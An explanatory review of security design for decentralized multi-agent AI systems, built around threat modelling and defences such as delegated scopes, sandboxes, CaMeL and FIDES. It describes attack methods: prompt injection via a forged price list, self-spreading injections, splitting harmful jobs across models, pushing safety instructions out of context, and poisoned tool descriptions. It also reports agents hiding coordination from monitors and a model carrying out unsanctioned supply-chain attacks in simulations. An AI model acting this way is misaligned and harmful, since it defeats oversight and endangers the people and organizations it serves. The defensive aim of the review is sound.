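# Security design for decentralized systems of AI agents

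## Why securing each agent does not secure the system

A decentralized system of AI agents is a group of AI programs that exchange messages and act on one another's output without a central coordinator, a single owner, or both. Early examples trade on markets, arrange appointments between people and help defend computer networks. Security by design means building limits and defences into such a system from the start, so that its safety does not depend on later patches. The subject is new, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) traces the name "multi-agent security" to a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper, considerably expanded in 2026, is an attempt to bring together under that name work that cryptographers, game theorists, network scientists and others had mostly done separately.

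### Agents, multi-agent systems and "decentralized"

An agent is a program built on an AI model that decides its own steps and acts through tools or messages. A tool is any outside function the program can call, such as a database search or a payment service. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office help desk contacted by an employee who is locked out of an account. A plain chatbot would only reply with advice. The help-desk agent verifies the employee's identity, looks for recent failed logins, checks the account's status, starts an approved reset and records what it did.

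Two or more agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system. They may do so by sending messages or by changing something they share, such as a calendar or a file. In Schroeder de Witt's definition, each agent makes its own decisions and may hold information that the others lack. Abuadbba and colleagues describe a team of agents that responds to computer break-ins. One agent watches alerts and opens a record, another gathers logs, another proposes or carries out a repair, and an oversight agent blocks any drastic step until it has approval. Ordinary programs have worked together for decades, but they exchange data in fixed formats, and an engineer can list every kind of message they may send. Agents often exchange plain language, in which a single sentence can contain both a request and a private detail, and a format check will not separate them.

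"Decentralized" has two easily confused senses: a system may have no coordinator, or it may have several owners. In a restaurant, a stock agent, a menu agent and an ordering agent might each act when a shared inventory list changes. No coordinator assigns their work, but the restaurant owns all three agents and can switch them off. When two people's assistants agree on a date for dinner, the system has two owners, and neither person can inspect or stop the other's assistant. A system with several owners can still have a coordinator, such as an online marketplace that matches buyers' agents with sellers' agents.

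The difference matters for defence because the restaurant's owner can impose any rule, while no one has the authority to impose one on the two dinner guests. The difficulty in the restaurant is that no one sees the whole operation while it runs.

### How two permitted actions add up to a leak

A hypothetical medical practice runs two agents. The records agent can read patient files and write to colleagues inside the practice, but it cannot contact anyone outside. The transport agent books taxis for patients. It can read internal messages and email taxi firms, but it cannot open patient files. The practice manager checked both sets of permissions and found no problem, since neither agent can both read a file and write to an outsider.

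The transport agent asks whether a patient needs a special vehicle. The records agent replies that she does, because she began chemotherapy last week and is too weak to climb steps. The transport agent copies the reply into its booking email to a taxi firm. The firm now knows that she is having chemotherapy, although both agents stayed within their permissions.

The flow of information can be written as file → records agent → transport agent → taxi firm. The manager wanted to guarantee that no chain of arrows, however long, leads from a file to an outsider, but checked only that no single agent has both an arrow from the files and an arrow to the outside. That check does not rule out a chain that passes through several agents. A security property composes if any system whose parts all have it also has it, and this one does not compose. Schroeder de Witt describes the same pattern with tools.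 A permitted read followed by a permitted write can amount to data theft, and permission systems that can evaluate a whole sequence of calls remain an open research problem.

No one attacked the medical practice, but an attacker can exploit the same gap on purpose, as Jones and colleagues showed in a 2024 experiment that Schroeder de Witt summarizes. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been removed. The attacker sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. When the job was to write code with a security hole, each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, while the two together succeeded 43 percent of the time. Both models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the method does not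 depend on these two models.

A chain of agents can also become inaccurate even when each agent introduces only a few errors. Schroeder de Witt describes a small experiment from a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the experimenters tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the article. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite lost roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which a reviewer who saw only one rewrite might easily accept. Newer models probably lose less per rewrite, but the losses still compound along the chain.

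*SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of systems built from language-model agents, concludes that security depends on how an attacker's influence crosses the boundaries between principals (the people or organizations the agents act for) and on what data and authority that influence can then reach. The cases above fit this conclusion. The review also cautions that a weakness researchers demonstrate in a benchmark need not be common in deployed systems, so the 43 percent above does not measure how often real systems fail in this way.

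Abuadbba and colleagues call securing individual agents necessary but not sufficient. In their example of a break-in team, an agent with a poisoned memory or overly broad permissions can do damage whatever the other agents do. But sound agents can also fail together, for instance when one misreads a pattern in the logs and the others repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus. Abuadbba and colleagues support this with argument and worked examples, not experiments. Combining agents does not always make a system less secure. Schroeder de Witt allows that a group might be more robust than any of its members if its designers use some agents to catch the faults of others. In either case, a designer cannot determine how secure the system is by examining each agent separately.

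### What the design inherits from older security

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for computers that many people use at once. Three apply to agents almost unchanged.

Least privilege means that each program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. For example, an agent that books a patient's taxi gets an address and a pick-up time but no access to the patient's file.

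Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so an agent that finds a new payment tool cannot use it until someone adds the tool to that agent's list. Mistakes will happen under any policy, but this default makes them easier to notice. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse it, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule for forbidding access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

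Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If at noon an owner withdraws an agent's right to issue refunds, a refund the agent attempts at 12:05 must fail, even though the agent passed the same check that morning. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

Applying all three principles to each agent separately does not prevent the leak at the medical practice. Each agent has roughly the access its job requires, the system refuses access by default, and it can check every read and every e-mail without finding a breach. A stricter reading of least privilege would have cut the reply down to "yes, a vehicle without steps", but that requires applying the principle to messages as well as agents. Another of the eight principles, which advises designers to minimize the mechanisms that users share, addresses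 the problem more directly. Every shared mechanism, including the practice's internal message channel, is a potential path for information.

Saltzer and Schroeder also described the control that the medical practice lacked, a restriction on what a recipient may do with data after its release. They called this putting strings on information. Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted such control. One, called ADEPT, labelled everything a program produced with the highest level of secrecy among the data the program had read. At the medical practice, such a rule, with a ban on sending labelled text outside, would have stopped the e-mail. It would also have stopped a harmless booking that the transport agent wrote in the same run, which suggests why designers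 hesitate to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute rules, but thought they "serve best as warnings", so that a violation is a reason to look again at that part of a design.

Zero trust came later, as a reaction to networks that guarded their outer edge and trusted everything inside it. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the underlying idea in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines an approach that treats the network as already compromised, decides on each request separately, and grants only the privileges needed. It does not trust a request on the basis of where it comes from or who owns the machine that sent it. The paper compares the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone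 who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted to move around the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever is being protected. Before restarting a server, a repair agent in the break-in team would therefore need proof of which agent sent the request and of that agent's authority to order this restart, even if the message came from inside the company.

This prevents much impersonation, but it leaves gaps that matter for agents. Proof of the sender's identity would not have helped the medical practice, where both agents were who they appeared to be. Schroeder de Witt notes that zero trust gives no guarantee against messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that it remains unclear how to apply its checks efficiently to agents that converse freely. Systems with several owners face a further limit because, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, an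 organization cannot impose its internal policies on outside parties such as general internet users. It can control what enters its own systems, but it has little say over how a stranger's agent behaves elsewhere.

### The case for defences that adapt and repair

All these principles shape rules that someone must write in advance. The epilogue of Schroeder de Witt's paper gives a reason to doubt that such rules will be enough. It draws on theories of collective intelligence in which groups gain new abilities near the "edge of chaos", a condition between order and randomness. It then considers future networks of highly capable agents that operate in that condition.

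If networks of agents do operate at a balance between disorder and rigidity, engineers could not rely on verifying the system before release, because its behaviour would be hard to predict and might change abruptly. Disturbances would spread quickly, and a local attack could grow into a general failure. A defence that ignores the balance might itself make the network disordered or rigid. The epilogue therefore proposes defences that work while the system runs and look for unusual changes in how the agents interact, rather than the known signatures of past attacks. It also proposes self-healing mechanisms modelled on the robustness of living organisms.

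Schroeder de Witt sketches this argument in a single paragraph, as a tentative vision for an era of decentralized superintelligence, and gives no model, algorithm or experiment for it. The works cited for its individual steps come mostly from the study of complex networks, epidemics and biology.

Parts of the argument hold without the edge of chaos, though. The same paper reports a test that gives some support to the warning about clumsy defences. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, the defence reworded every message between the agents to destroy any hidden signals. Without rewording, 15 of 50 attempts to build a small game succeeded fully and 16 failed. With simple rewording, 4 succeeded and 30 failed. A version that took context into account did no better, with 3 successes and 33 failures, and some capacity for hidden signals survived anyway. The defence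 damaged the cooperation that made the system useful without tipping it into chaos, and the same could happen in an orderly system.

Schroeder de Witt notes that some hidden coordination between agents may leave no trace for an anomaly monitor to find. The paper therefore also calls for limits on permissions, resources and shared data that cap the worst possible harm even when nobody detects an attack. Adaptive defences should be added to these fixed limits but cannot replace them.

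The paper suggests four strategies: adaptation, self-healing, containment and the tuning of dynamics. The first two appear by name in the epilogue, and containment has its own earlier section. The tuning of dynamics is the constructive counterpart to the paper's warning about clumsy defences.

- Runtime adaptation: changing permissions, checks or connections while the system runs, in response to what monitors or operators observe.
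- Containment: keeping a failure that has begun from reaching further agents, for example by cutting a link.
- Self-healing: detecting a damaged agent, limiting its effect, repairing or replacing it, and readmitting it when it is sound.
- Tuning of dynamics: setting which agents influence which, and how strongly, so that faults tend to die out while useful information still gets through.

Security measures can work against one another. Cutting a link may contain a fault but also separate the faulty agent from the one neighbour that would have corrected it.

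## Mapping the agents, the attackers and the losses to prevent

The manager of the medical practice checked two lists of permissions but missed the path between them, which a map of the whole system would have shown. Security engineers call this kind of mapping threat modelling. Before building anything, they write down what the system must protect, who or what might harm it, and by which routes. Schroeder de Witt points out that any claim that a defence is adequate depends on such a threat model.

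For a system of agents the map takes five steps:

1. List the losses that must not happen.
2. List the agents, with their owners, models, tools, memories and credentials.
3. Draw the interaction graph, a map with agents as points and a link wherever one agent's output reaches another.
4. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that should not fully trust each other.
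5. State what an attacker controls, and which harms nobody can undo.

The losses come first because they decide how much detail the other steps need.

### A purchasing network of 24 agents

An invented example makes the steps concrete; its figures are illustrations, not measurements. Four companies, A, B, C and D, buy the same materials and pool their orders to get better prices. Each company runs six agents:

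- One contact agent exchanges messages with the other companies and receives suppliers' documents.
- One planner decides what to buy and gives the other agents their tasks.
- One payments agent instructs the company's bank. No other agent can.
- Three workers read documents, compare quotes and keep the supplier records.

The network is decentralized in both senses, because it has four owners and no agent coordinates the four companies. Within each company, however, the planner coordinates the agents, and one owner can stop all six.

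The assets are the money in four bank accounts, the credentials that move it, the supplier records, each company's confidential prices and the ability to keep buying. The owners agree on three unacceptable losses:

- Misdirected payment: money goes to an account that no person at the paying company has approved.
- Price leak: one company's confidential prices reach another company or an outsider.
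- Purchasing halt: two or more companies cannot place orders for a full working day.

With this wording, anyone can tell afterwards whether a loss occurred, which would not be possible if the requirement were only that "the system must be secure". The wording also exposes a conflict early, because switching off every agent at the first alarm prevents the first two losses but causes the third.

### Drawing the links, including the hidden ones

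In the inventory, companies A, B and C run all their agents on one vendor's model, and D uses a different vendor. Each company's six agents can all read and write a shared store of notes. The inventory needs a separate column for credentials because, as Schroeder de Witt notes, most current deployments let agents reuse the account of a person or an existing service. If A's three worker agents all log in as the purchasing manager and one of them changes a supplier's record, the log will attribute the change to the manager, and nobody can tell which agent made it.

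The first links in the interaction graph are messages. In each company, the planner exchanges messages with the other five agents, which gives 5 links per company and 20 in all. The four contact agents also exchange messages with one another, which adds 6. In this graph of 26 links, every route from a contact agent to a payments agent in the same company passes through the planner, so the planner looks like the natural place for a check.

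Whatever one agent writes in the shared notes can reach the other five without any message. Six agents form 15 pairs, so each company has 15 links, and the network has 4 × 15 + 6 = 66. The contact agent is now one step from the payments agent, and a check at the planner no longer covers every route. A designer who works from message logs will miss the shared memory and leave the 40 links it adds off the map, which makes a fault look less able to spread than it is.

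Some trust boundaries are obvious, such as the points where suppliers' documents enter, where the four contact agents meet and where a payments agent reaches the bank. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, would also treat every memory store as a trust boundary, because a malicious entry in long-term memory can shape an agent's actions in later sessions. They recommend controlling who can write to each store, checking what goes in, validating what comes out and recording where each item came from.

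They also describe a weakness inside a single agent that belongs in the inventory. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so an attacker can chat harmlessly until the safety instructions at the beginning drop out, and then send the malicious request. The designer should note where each agent's instructions sit and whether ordinary conversation can push them out.

### From a forged document to a payment

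Suppose an attacker has broken into the mailbox of a genuine supplier and sends company A a new price list. In one line among the prices, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives an account number, and asks the reader to update its records and tell its partners. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

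1. A's contact agent accepts the document, which comes from the supplier's real address.
2. A worker copies the prices and the new account number into the shared notes, without recording their source.
3. Eleven days later an $18,000 invoice from the supplier falls due, and the planner tells the payments agent to pay it.
4. The payments agent looks up the account in the notes and sends the money to the attacker.

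Meanwhile A's contact agent has passed the news to B, C and D, whose agents record it too.

The payments agent never reads the forged document. It receives a normal instruction about a real invoice and checks the company's own records, so a filter on its incoming messages would find nothing wrong. The damage happened at the second step, when a stranger's claim was recorded as fact in those records.

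The map helps to choose where to intervene. A better filter on suppliers' documents would stop some forgeries, but a false account number could also enter through a partner company or a worker's mistake. All of these routes cross the boundary between the notes and the payments agent. They can all be covered by a rule there that a person must confirm any changed account by calling a phone number already on file, provided that the agents cannot edit that phone number.

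The request to "tell its partners" is a mild version of an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2024. Schroeder de Witt reports that Lee and Tiwari built text prompts that agents, once compromised, automatically forwarded to others. He also reports that Gu and colleagues showed how one manipulated image could infect up to a million agents, with the number of hops growing only logarithmically with the size of the group. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, twenty rounds are enough to reach a million. Those experiments used models that are now old, but the attack requires only agents that act on what they read and can write to others.

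### What an attacker can do in December 2026

Forging a document takes little skill, but a threat model must also consider an attacker who breaks into the computers that run the agents. Recent tests give some evidence of how hard this is. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on an earlier simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended.

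In December AISI published results from a much harder one, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

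In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started with network access but no account in the company's Windows system, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, its machines ran automated protection, and its builders had planted no weakness for the models to find. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

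Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defender responded to the intrusion. One group of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as internal machines and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

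These results are weak evidence about a network with an alert security team, but they make it unwise to assume that hardening alone will keep an intruder away from the agents' machines. Ordinary criminals may not have such a model yet, since the public versions have safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's controls, trailed the best models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 evaluations and by less in a later comparison. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. A purchasing network meant to run for several years should plan for the possibility that they will.

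Schroeder de Witt suggests adding questions specific to agents to the usual ones about an attacker's motives and skills: where the attacker sits in the graph, how far its influence reaches, and whether it can alter the agents' goals or shared memory. Computer security usually assumes, as the worst case, that all compromised parts cooperate as one adversary. For the purchasing network, two types of attacker cover most cases. A forger can put text into suppliers' documents but controls no agent. In a captured company, the attacker controls all six of the company's agents, along with its notes and credentials, and can tell each of the other three companies something different. If company B is captured, the owner of company A can control only what A accepts from B and reveals to it.

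The map should also mark irreversible harms. A settled bank transfer usually cannot be reversed, and a leaked price can never be made secret again, whereas a halt in purchasing causes only a temporary delay.

### The properties of an attack that change the design

Schroeder de Witt describes attacks by properties that cut across the named categories, because a designer cannot tell from an attack's name which defence could work against it. Six of these properties bear directly on design, and the table matches each to a defence. The entry for time horizon is an inference from the paper's description of slow attacks.

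| Property | Question for the designer | Defence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Does the attack leave a trace that a monitor could find? | Monitoring if it does; fixed limits on permissions, money and data if it does not |
| Locality | Does it show in one agent, or only across several? | Checks on one agent, or on the whole sequence of actions |
| Cascading | Does it reach agents that never dealt with the attacker? | Divisions in the network, and circuit breakers: rules that stop a link or an action automatically when a measured limit is crossed |
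| Time horizon | Does it finish in one exchange, or unfold over weeks? | Checks on each message, or expiry dates and repeated checks on stored data |
| Attributability | Can anyone trace the harm to an agent? | A separate identity for each agent and a record of every handover |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | Restoring an earlier state if so; hard stops and human approval beforehand if not |

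Detectability matters most when choosing a defense. If A's contact agent were leaking confidential prices to B in messages hidden too well for any monitor to find, A could protect those prices by keeping them out of the agent's reach, but not by adding more monitoring.

Because staff time is scarce, the owners can use reversibility to decide which actions people should approve. Approving every entry in the shared notes would exhaust the staff, and a bad entry can usually be restored from a backup. Wibowo and Polyzos warn, though, that some databases used for agent memory only mark a record as deleted and remove it later, in a resource-intensive clean-up. A payment to a new account is harder to reverse, so it deserves approval in advance. Many harms are only partly reversible. For example, cancelling a stolen credential prevents further misuse, but the thief keeps whatever they have already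 obtained with it.

The properties also compound. Anyone who compares the two account numbers can easily detect the forged price list, but it passes through several agents, lies dormant for eleven days, spreads to three other companies and ends in a transfer that the bank may be unable to recall. A designer can sometimes change one of these properties. For example, if A holds the first payment to any changed account for three days, the loss stays reversible during that time.

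### What the published lists find and miss

Several organizations publish general lists of what can go wrong with agents. These lists work best as a check on an existing map, because the four companies must decide for themselves which losses they cannot accept.

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software risks, has the shortest list. Its announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The forged price list matches at least three of them. The announcement says the risks are not theoretical and gives a specific case for six. The four without a case include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, the two risks most specific to multi-agent systems. Both may still be important,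 but there is less published evidence for them.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organization's longer list of 15 threats to systems of several agents. *Threat Taxonomy*, an independent online playbook, adds 32 threats to that list, arranged by the layers of the MAESTRO framework. Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* because older methods barely considered interactions between agents.

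MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: models, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and the wider market of agents. It helps designers find parts that a diagram of the agents leaves out. For example, an attacker might feed false data to the monitoring system or alter the registry in which agents look one another up. But no layered list shows how a real attack crosses layers. The forged document enters from outside, is stored in the data layer and causes harm through a tool. Huang asks designers to consider how the layers interact, but they still need the interaction graph to find the attack's actual route.

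Microsoft's taxonomy comes from exercises in which testers attacked agent systems. Schroeder de Witt counts 27 categories in it, including "multi-agent jailbreaks" and "agent flow manipulation". The taxonomy is useful for deciding what to test, but Schroeder de Witt argues that it and similar lists mostly cover what an attacker can do to a system, so they help less with behaviour that arises between the agents themselves.

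MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is instead based on records of runs that failed although nobody attacked them. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. A designer who uses it will look for problems such as a worker that withholds a fact from the planner, or a planner that declares a task finished too early. But it is based on failed tasks, and a run can cause harm even when it completes its task, as in the medical practice example, where the taxi arrived as booked.

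### Shared models and accidents

A map that shows every link can still mislead if it treats agents running on the same model as independent. Eighteen of the 24 agents share one model. Suppose workers at A, B and C each examine the forged price list, and each has a 10 percent chance of accepting it. All three would accept it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if the errors came from a flaw in the shared model that affected them identically. Engineers call such a flaw a common cause, meaning a single fault that disables several agents or defences together. Drawing the model as a separate point on the map, linked to every agent that runs on it, corrects this.

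Maps also tend to leave out harm that begins without an outside attacker. A worker that misreads a digit in a blurred scan can misdirect a payment by the same route the forger used. An agent may also take steps that nobody authorised. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Schroeder de Witt recommends recording where the harmful intent comes from, because the same damage can need a different remedy depending on its source. For example, tighter limits on user access will stop a malicious user but not an agent that has learned harmful behaviour.

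Sometimes no single agent is at fault. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies, which Schroeder de Witt cites, concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The purchasing network could fail in a similar way on a smaller scale. Four planners see the price of steel rise and each orders early to avoid paying more. Their orders push the price higher, so each orders earlier still, until two of the companies have spent their entire budgets.

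## Limiting what each agent can do

A fixed spending limit reduces losses whether the cause is a forger, a misread scan or a bad idea that several agents share. Suppose four companies' planning agents share a bad idea and buy steel too early. Nobody has attacked them, so a monitor looking for malicious messages would find none. If each company's bank capped weekly spending, the agents would still waste money, but they could not empty a budget.

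### Identities and delegated rights

If A's three workers share a login with the purchasing manager, the log becomes confusing and each worker gets all of the manager's rights. Each of the 24 agents therefore needs its own identity, and credentials that specify what it may do and when that permission ends. If a credential expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it can't use it for long.

Agents also hand work to one another, and rights travel with the work. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a person's behalf, can record who acted for whom. But as Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out, it does not reduce the rights at each handover. In Muruaga's design a program outside the AI model does this. It describes an agent's rights as a scope with four parts: the resources R it may touch, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may see, and the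 combinations of actions X that it must not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the program combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent acts for another, it has only the permissions that both agents' scopes contain, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. Suppose A's planner may read invoices and request payments, and a worker's role allows reading invoices and searching the web. A worker acting for the planner may then only read invoices. If the planner is forbidden to combine reading confidential prices with messaging an outsider, so is the worker. A ban on this kind of combination would have stopped the leak at the medical practice if the system had counted both agents' actions as one session.

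The design also sets budgets that can only shrink along the chain, including one for computing and one for irreversible effects. Muruaga tested the design against an attacker who had already fooled the model, inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero. The task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

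The design does not check the arguments of each call, so an agent that is allowed to make payments can pay the wrong account. Preventing this requires a rule about the arguments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that can compare each request with a list of allowed payees and withdraw some tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

### One payment under broad and narrow rights

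The $18,000 invoice in the purchasing network illustrates the value of these limits. Company A has $600,000 in its account (the figures are again illustrative). Under broad rights, the payments agent holds a permanent credential that can send any amount to any account.

When the agent has narrow rights, an ordinary program called a gateway sits between it and the bank. After matching an invoice to an order, the gateway issues a credential for that invoice alone. The credential expires after 15 minutes and covers at most the invoiced amount. The money can go only to the account listed for that supplier, and only people, not agents, can edit the list. The gateway also stops all payments once the day's total reaches $40,000.

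| What has gone wrong | Greatest loss under broad rights | Greatest loss under narrow rights |
|---|---|---|
| The notes contain the forged account number | $18,000 | $0 |
| An attacker controls the payments agent | $600,000 | $0 |
| An attacker controls the payments agent, and a person has wrongly approved the forged account | $600,000 | $18,000 |
| The same, and the attacker can also forge orders and invoices | $600,000 | $40,000 a day |

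As the last row shows, a spending cap only limits how fast money leaves the account. At $40,000 a day, the account is empty after 15 days, so the cap helps the company only if someone checks the payments before then.

### Sandboxes and approvals

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach on the computer. It matters most for agents that write and run code. *SPA* (2026) describes a strict version that can run a tool in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system, an unprivileged user account and a time limit. Commercial coding agents use milder forms. For instance, *PlanTwin* (2026) reports that Claude Code restricts access to files and the network through the operating system.

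The operating system can also enforce which tools an agent may call. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test of this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The model saw the same list of functions in two configurations, and only the rights granted by the kernel changed. When the model was fooled, attacks succeeded less often if it had fewer rights. Because the prompt was identical, the improvement must have come from the kernel. However, even a perfect sandbox does not make a permitted tool safe, since a payments agent inside it can still pay the wrong person.

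Irreversible acts need a person's approval. An attacker may override an instruction in the agent's prompt such as "always ask before paying", so Muruaga puts the check in a program that refuses the action unless it receives a valid approval. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) notes that if the plan is wrong, carefully supervising every step still produces the wrong outcome, and recommends that an expert approve the whole plan in high-risk work. At company A, the buyer would therefore see "pay this supplier, at an account that changed eleven days ago" rather than only a completed transfer form.

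### Tool descriptions and agent cards

Two common protocols determine much of what an agent learns about the tools and agents around it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardizes how an agent connects to tools and data. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, standardizes how agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, address and login method.

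Both protocols help programs from different makers work together, but neither can guarantee that a description is honest. The model reads the description to decide what to do, so whoever writes it can influence the model. Suppose A's staff approve a supplier's price-lookup tool. A month later, the supplier adds a sentence to the tool's description asking agents to include the latest quotes from competing suppliers "for comparison". The tool's name and inputs are unchanged, but the next time A's worker asks for a price, it may hand over confidential data.

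Checking tool descriptions and agent cards deserves particular care because some of the strongest defences assume that the descriptions are accurate. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption openly, and the CaMeL design described below relies on it too. A designer should keep a copy of each description and card that a person has approved, and compare it with the current one at every connection. If anything has changed, the system should block the tool or agent until someone has reviewed the change. A digital signature on an agent card proves who published it, but the publisher may still be lying about what the agent does.

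### CaMeL: planning before reading

An agent with narrow rights can still misuse them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a buyer at company A asks the agent to pay today's steel invoice if the amount matches the order.

1. A privileged model sees the buyer's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the order, and pay if they match.
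2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the amount as a value, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
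4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the approved list, a number taken from the invoice fails the check.

If a program is complete before the system opens an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, but it can still corrupt a value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an attacker can manipulate the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, and that the model's output may carry false data or new injections to whatever reads it next.

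The policy checks matter as much as the separation of the models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which, with one model and the checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL must also track untrusted data completely. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data still succeeded about a quarter of the time against CaMeL with ordinary tracking, partly because values lost their labels when they passed through the quarantined model. Only the strict version, which also tracks how untrusted data influences the program's choices, stopped all of these attacks.

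CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection does not carry over to a system of several CaMeL agents. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The orchestrator and the database agent correctly treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

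Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels, one for the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and one for data, which the receiving agent's planner cannot see. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these tests show little about how much the defenses help the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still succeed.

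The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. It would cover the planner and its five agents inside company A if they stopped using the shared notes as a side channel. It does not yet cover the four contact agents, because they talk to one another as equals.

### FIDES and compiled policies

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it does not require a complete plan in advance. If a result is untrusted, FIDES hides it behind a variable name, and the model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

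Every piece of data has one label for trust and another for permitted readers. If companies A, B and C may read one price, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a total computed from both. The policy blocks a consequential action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. When the planner needs to know something about text hidden from it, it can ask a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls the text then controls only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. *L3M* (2026) applies the same idea to bug reports. A reader with no rights examines the report and can return only one of three predetermined words.

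With its policies on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be real. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, it completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks, while an ordinary agent completed 37.5 percent with the policies on and 98.8 percent with them off.

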